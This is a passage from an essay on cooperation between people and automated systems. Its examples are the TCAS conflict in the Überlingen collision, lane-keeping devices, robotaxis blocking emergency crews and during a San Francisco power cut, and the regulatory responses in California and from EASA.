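The two TCAS units cooperated on a plan with each other but not with the controller, who had agreed on a different plan with the Tupolev's crew. Only the Tupolev's crew knew about both the command to climb and the instruction to descend, and they had seconds to choose between them. They faced several conditions that weaken the argument that users and designers can manage all the interference, including a lack of time and spare attention.

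The copilot tried to exercise what Hoc calls mutual control when he noticed that the crew's action didn't fit the command and pointed it out. But he had no assigned role, and the BFU describes a steep difference in authority between him and the instructor. The device could only repeat its command in stronger terms. It couldn't tell the crew that the other aircraft was descending because of a matching command, information that might have changed the instructor's mind.

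The devices detected that the danger remained, but their response made it worse. They coordinated their first commands but not the stronger ones that followed. The Boeing's device commanded a steeper descent, and as the crew complied, the difference in altitude between the two aircraft shrank.

TCAS could in principle have reversed its commands and sent the Boeing up. The version on board did this only if the aircraft that had been lower was now more than 100 feet above the other. The designers had set this condition to prevent frequent reversals, which would have made pilots trust the device less. At Überlingen, the two aircraft descended almost together, so they never met the condition. Engineers had developed a modification for this problem before the accident. In the simulation, the modified device reversed its commands, which would have separated the aircraft if the Boeing's crew had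 responded.

A fairly small change to the device could therefore have made up for a crew following someone else's instruction. The device would only have needed to detect that they were descending, not why, and change its own plan. This is more know-how-to-cooperate than the original device had, though far less than Klein and colleagues require of a team player.

### The rule for pilots

The Tupolev's crew also lacked a clear rule. Their operations manual called air traffic control the main means of avoiding collisions but prohibited manoeuvres contrary to a TCAS command. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a "backup" to air traffic control, which a pilot could take to mean that the controller came first. The BFU found similar ambiguities in the documents of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards.

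Officials disagreed about what those documents meant. According to the German broadcaster DW, European officials insisted that pilots had to obey the device, while Russian officials said pilots should consider both instructions and decide for themselves. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the ambiguity had led national regulators and manufacturers to different interpretations. It adds that Skyguide, the Swiss company responsible for the Zurich centre, accepted criticism of its training and safety management.

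The BFU argued that the only possible procedure was to follow the TCAS command at once and then tell the controller. Pilots at night cannot judge another aircraft's altitude and path by eye, so they have no better basis for a decision than TCAS. In 2003, ICAO changed its procedures to require pilots to follow TCAS commands even if they conflict with a controller's instructions. A later version of TCAS, which became compulsory for airliners in Europe by the end of 2015, improved the logic for reversing commands.

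Those two changes support different sides of the argument about cooperative machines. The rule removes the conflict without changing the device, by specifying in advance who gives way. Millot and Lemoine would call this a matter of organisation. The new logic makes the device slightly more able to adapt when people break the rule. Aviation adopted both, which seems sensible, since a rule that works only when everyone follows it should not be the final safeguard.

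The rule also has a gap that better logic would not close. A controller is supposed to stop directing an aircraft once its pilot reports a TCAS command, but he may keep giving instructions until he hears the report. At Überlingen, the controller gave his second instruction seven seconds after the command. He could have learned of the command sooner from an automatic signal on his screen, if he was looking at it. Such a signal would make the device more observable to him without requiring it to understand what he was doing.

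### When the car and the driver disagree

The rule for pilots would be a bad one for drivers. Suppose a driver moves towards the middle of the road to give a cyclist more room, and a lane-keeping device steers back towards the centre of the lane. The device is doing its task competently, but it should give way because the driver has seen a cyclist that it has not detected. Whether the driver or the device should yield depends largely on which has the better information, and in a car this can change from one minute to the next.

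Hoc and colleagues criticise earlier models of automation for dividing up tasks mainly according to what the machine requires. Their own framework starts from what the driver requires of a partner. Under this framework, one device can cause both positive and negative interference. The device in the cyclist example might have helped the same driver a minute earlier by correcting a drift out of the lane. The same steering movement could be helpful or harmful depending on what the driver is trying to do, and the device has no information about that.

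A designer can deal with the conflict in several ways. The device could switch off when the driver uses the indicator, but a driver avoiding a cyclist may not signal. It could apply so little force that the driver easily overrides it, but it would then be less useful to a driver who has fallen asleep. It could also detect the cyclist, which would improve its know-how and remove this conflict, but not a similar conflict when the driver avoids a pothole. A device that yields to any deliberate movement of the wheel must distinguish deliberate movements from careless ones, which requires a small amount of know-how-to-cooperate.

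Hoc and colleagues suggest that poor communication between driver and machine causes many of the psychological problems with automation in cars. This is plausible when the driver is surprised, as when a device switches itself off without a clear signal. It explains complacency less well, since a driver who has stopped watching the road may miss even a clear signal. Better communication also might not have helped the drivers in Shirado and colleagues' experiment, who stopped taking turns once autosteering took the decision away from them. Hoc and colleagues based their suggestion on applying a framework to other people's findings, so it is more a hypothesis to test than a result.

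### Robotaxis, fire crews and failed traffic lights

A driverless car has no one at the wheel to cooperate with other people on the road. Firefighters and police officers direct traffic with gestures, shouts and improvised barriers, and they expect drivers to work out what they want. In 2023, San Francisco's fire department complained that robotaxis had driven into emergency scenes and blocked its vehicles. A car that stops when it is unsure may be following a reasonable safety rule, and may avoid hitting anyone. But if it stops in front of a fire station, it interferes with firefighters' work, and its designers' usual measures of safety might not count that interference.

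Stopping and asking for help seems a better policy, because it lets a person supply the know-how the car lacks, but it has limits. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and some of Waymo's robotaxis stopped at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo later explained that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. During the power cut, so many cars asked at once that some had to wait for an answer.

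A hypothetical example shows how quickly a queue can grow. Suppose ten remote workers each take 30 seconds to answer a car's request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. On a normal day, five requests arrive each minute and hardly any cars wait. If a power cut raises this to 30 a minute, the queue grows by ten cars every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last one in line will wait 15 minutes for an answer.

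Each car in this example behaves cooperatively by asking someone who knows better when it recognises that it may be about to make a mistake. The trouble comes when the whole fleet asks for help at the same time. Human drivers may also hesitate at a dead traffic light, but they don't all have to consult the same ten people. A designer could hire more remote workers or let the cars rely more on their own judgement when a whole district has lost power. For the second option, the cars must recognise that the power cut affects everyone, including the people they would normally ask.

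The people around the car also have the least time to adapt to it in an emergency. A resident who sees the same robotaxis every day may learn how they behave at her junction, but a fire crew on its way to a burning building has no reason to study them and probably can't spare anyone to stand beside one and talk to its operator.

### What regulators ask for

California responded mostly by giving people more control. Under a 2024 state law whose requirements were to apply from July 2026, companies must keep a telephone line for emergency services and fit driverless cars with a two-way voice link, so that an emergency worker near the car can speak to a remote operator. Emergency officials can also tell a company to keep its cars out of an area, and the company must direct its fleet accordingly within two minutes.

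These requirements make the car easier to direct, even if it doesn't understand a firefighter's wave. They fit the view that people can do the cooperating, as long as the designers give them the means. But the voice link depends on the remote operators, and if they are busy with hundreds of other cars, a firefighter may have to wait unless the company gives emergency calls priority. Keeping cars out of an area works better when the emergency services know in advance where they will need the road, so it is less useful to the first fire engine to arrive.

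The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning in aviation goes further in distinguishing levels of cooperative ability, separating "cooperation" from "collaboration". In cooperation, the system helps a user reach the user's own goal, following a preset division of tasks, and tells the user what it has done. The two needn't share an understanding of the situation. In collaboration, the user and the system work towards a shared goal, and they need to share that understanding, communicate, and change their strategy and division of tasks as they go.

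The agency's "cooperation" therefore requires much less than Hoc's. The machine in the AMANDA experiments would roughly qualify, since the controllers gave it a plan and it worked out the details. A machine that negotiated with them about which aircraft to turn would be collaborating. The distinction is useful to designers because it connects the amount of know-how-to-cooperate with the job. It also suggests that a collaborating machine needs extra checks, because people must be able to follow a division of work that may change during use.

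### What accident records leave out

Investigators begin work after something has gone wrong, so their records can't show how often the same poor cooperation does no harm. At Zurich, one controller had covered for two on quiet nights for years. Presumably every aircraft passed safely on most of those nights, so nobody wrote a report.

Finding bad communication between people and machines in nine out of ten accidents would not show that it raises the risk of an accident if it were just as common on uneventful days. To estimate the risk, researchers would also need to observe ordinary work, as Mackay did when she sat with controllers through quiet and busy periods. She saw several near misses during her months near Paris, but several months at one centre are too few to estimate the risk of anything as rare as a collision.

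Near misses supply some of the cases that a list of collisions leaves out. James Albright's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* describes one over Japan in January 2001, in which a trainee controller gave an airliner an instruction that conflicted with its TCAS command. The pilots of the two aircraft saw each other and narrowly avoided a collision. The controller and the TCAS devices had interfered with each other in much the same way as at Überlingen, where the aircraft collided, but the outcome depended on whether the pilots could get out of the way in time.

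An encounter that ends well may also be weaker evidence than it looks. The Büro für Flugunfalluntersuchungen's *Schlussbericht BER1315/HLX3680*, a Swiss accident investigation report, describes two airliners whose crews reported following TCAS commands, one to climb and the other to descend. The descending crew received its command while the first officer was still repeating a controller's instruction to descend. The two instructions happened to agree. The encounter shows the two devices working as intended, but it doesn't show what that crew would have done if the controller had told them to climb.

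It is harder still to know whether a machine that cooperated better would have prevented an accident. The simulation of the modified TCAS is unusually good evidence because the investigators could run the new logic on recordings of both flights. But it shows only which commands the device would have given. The Boeing's pilots had just been told to descend, then to descend faster, and would have had to climb instead when the same device commanded it, with perhaps 20 seconds left. They might well have done so, since they had followed its earlier commands promptly. The Tupolev's new command would have been to descend, which its crew were already doing.
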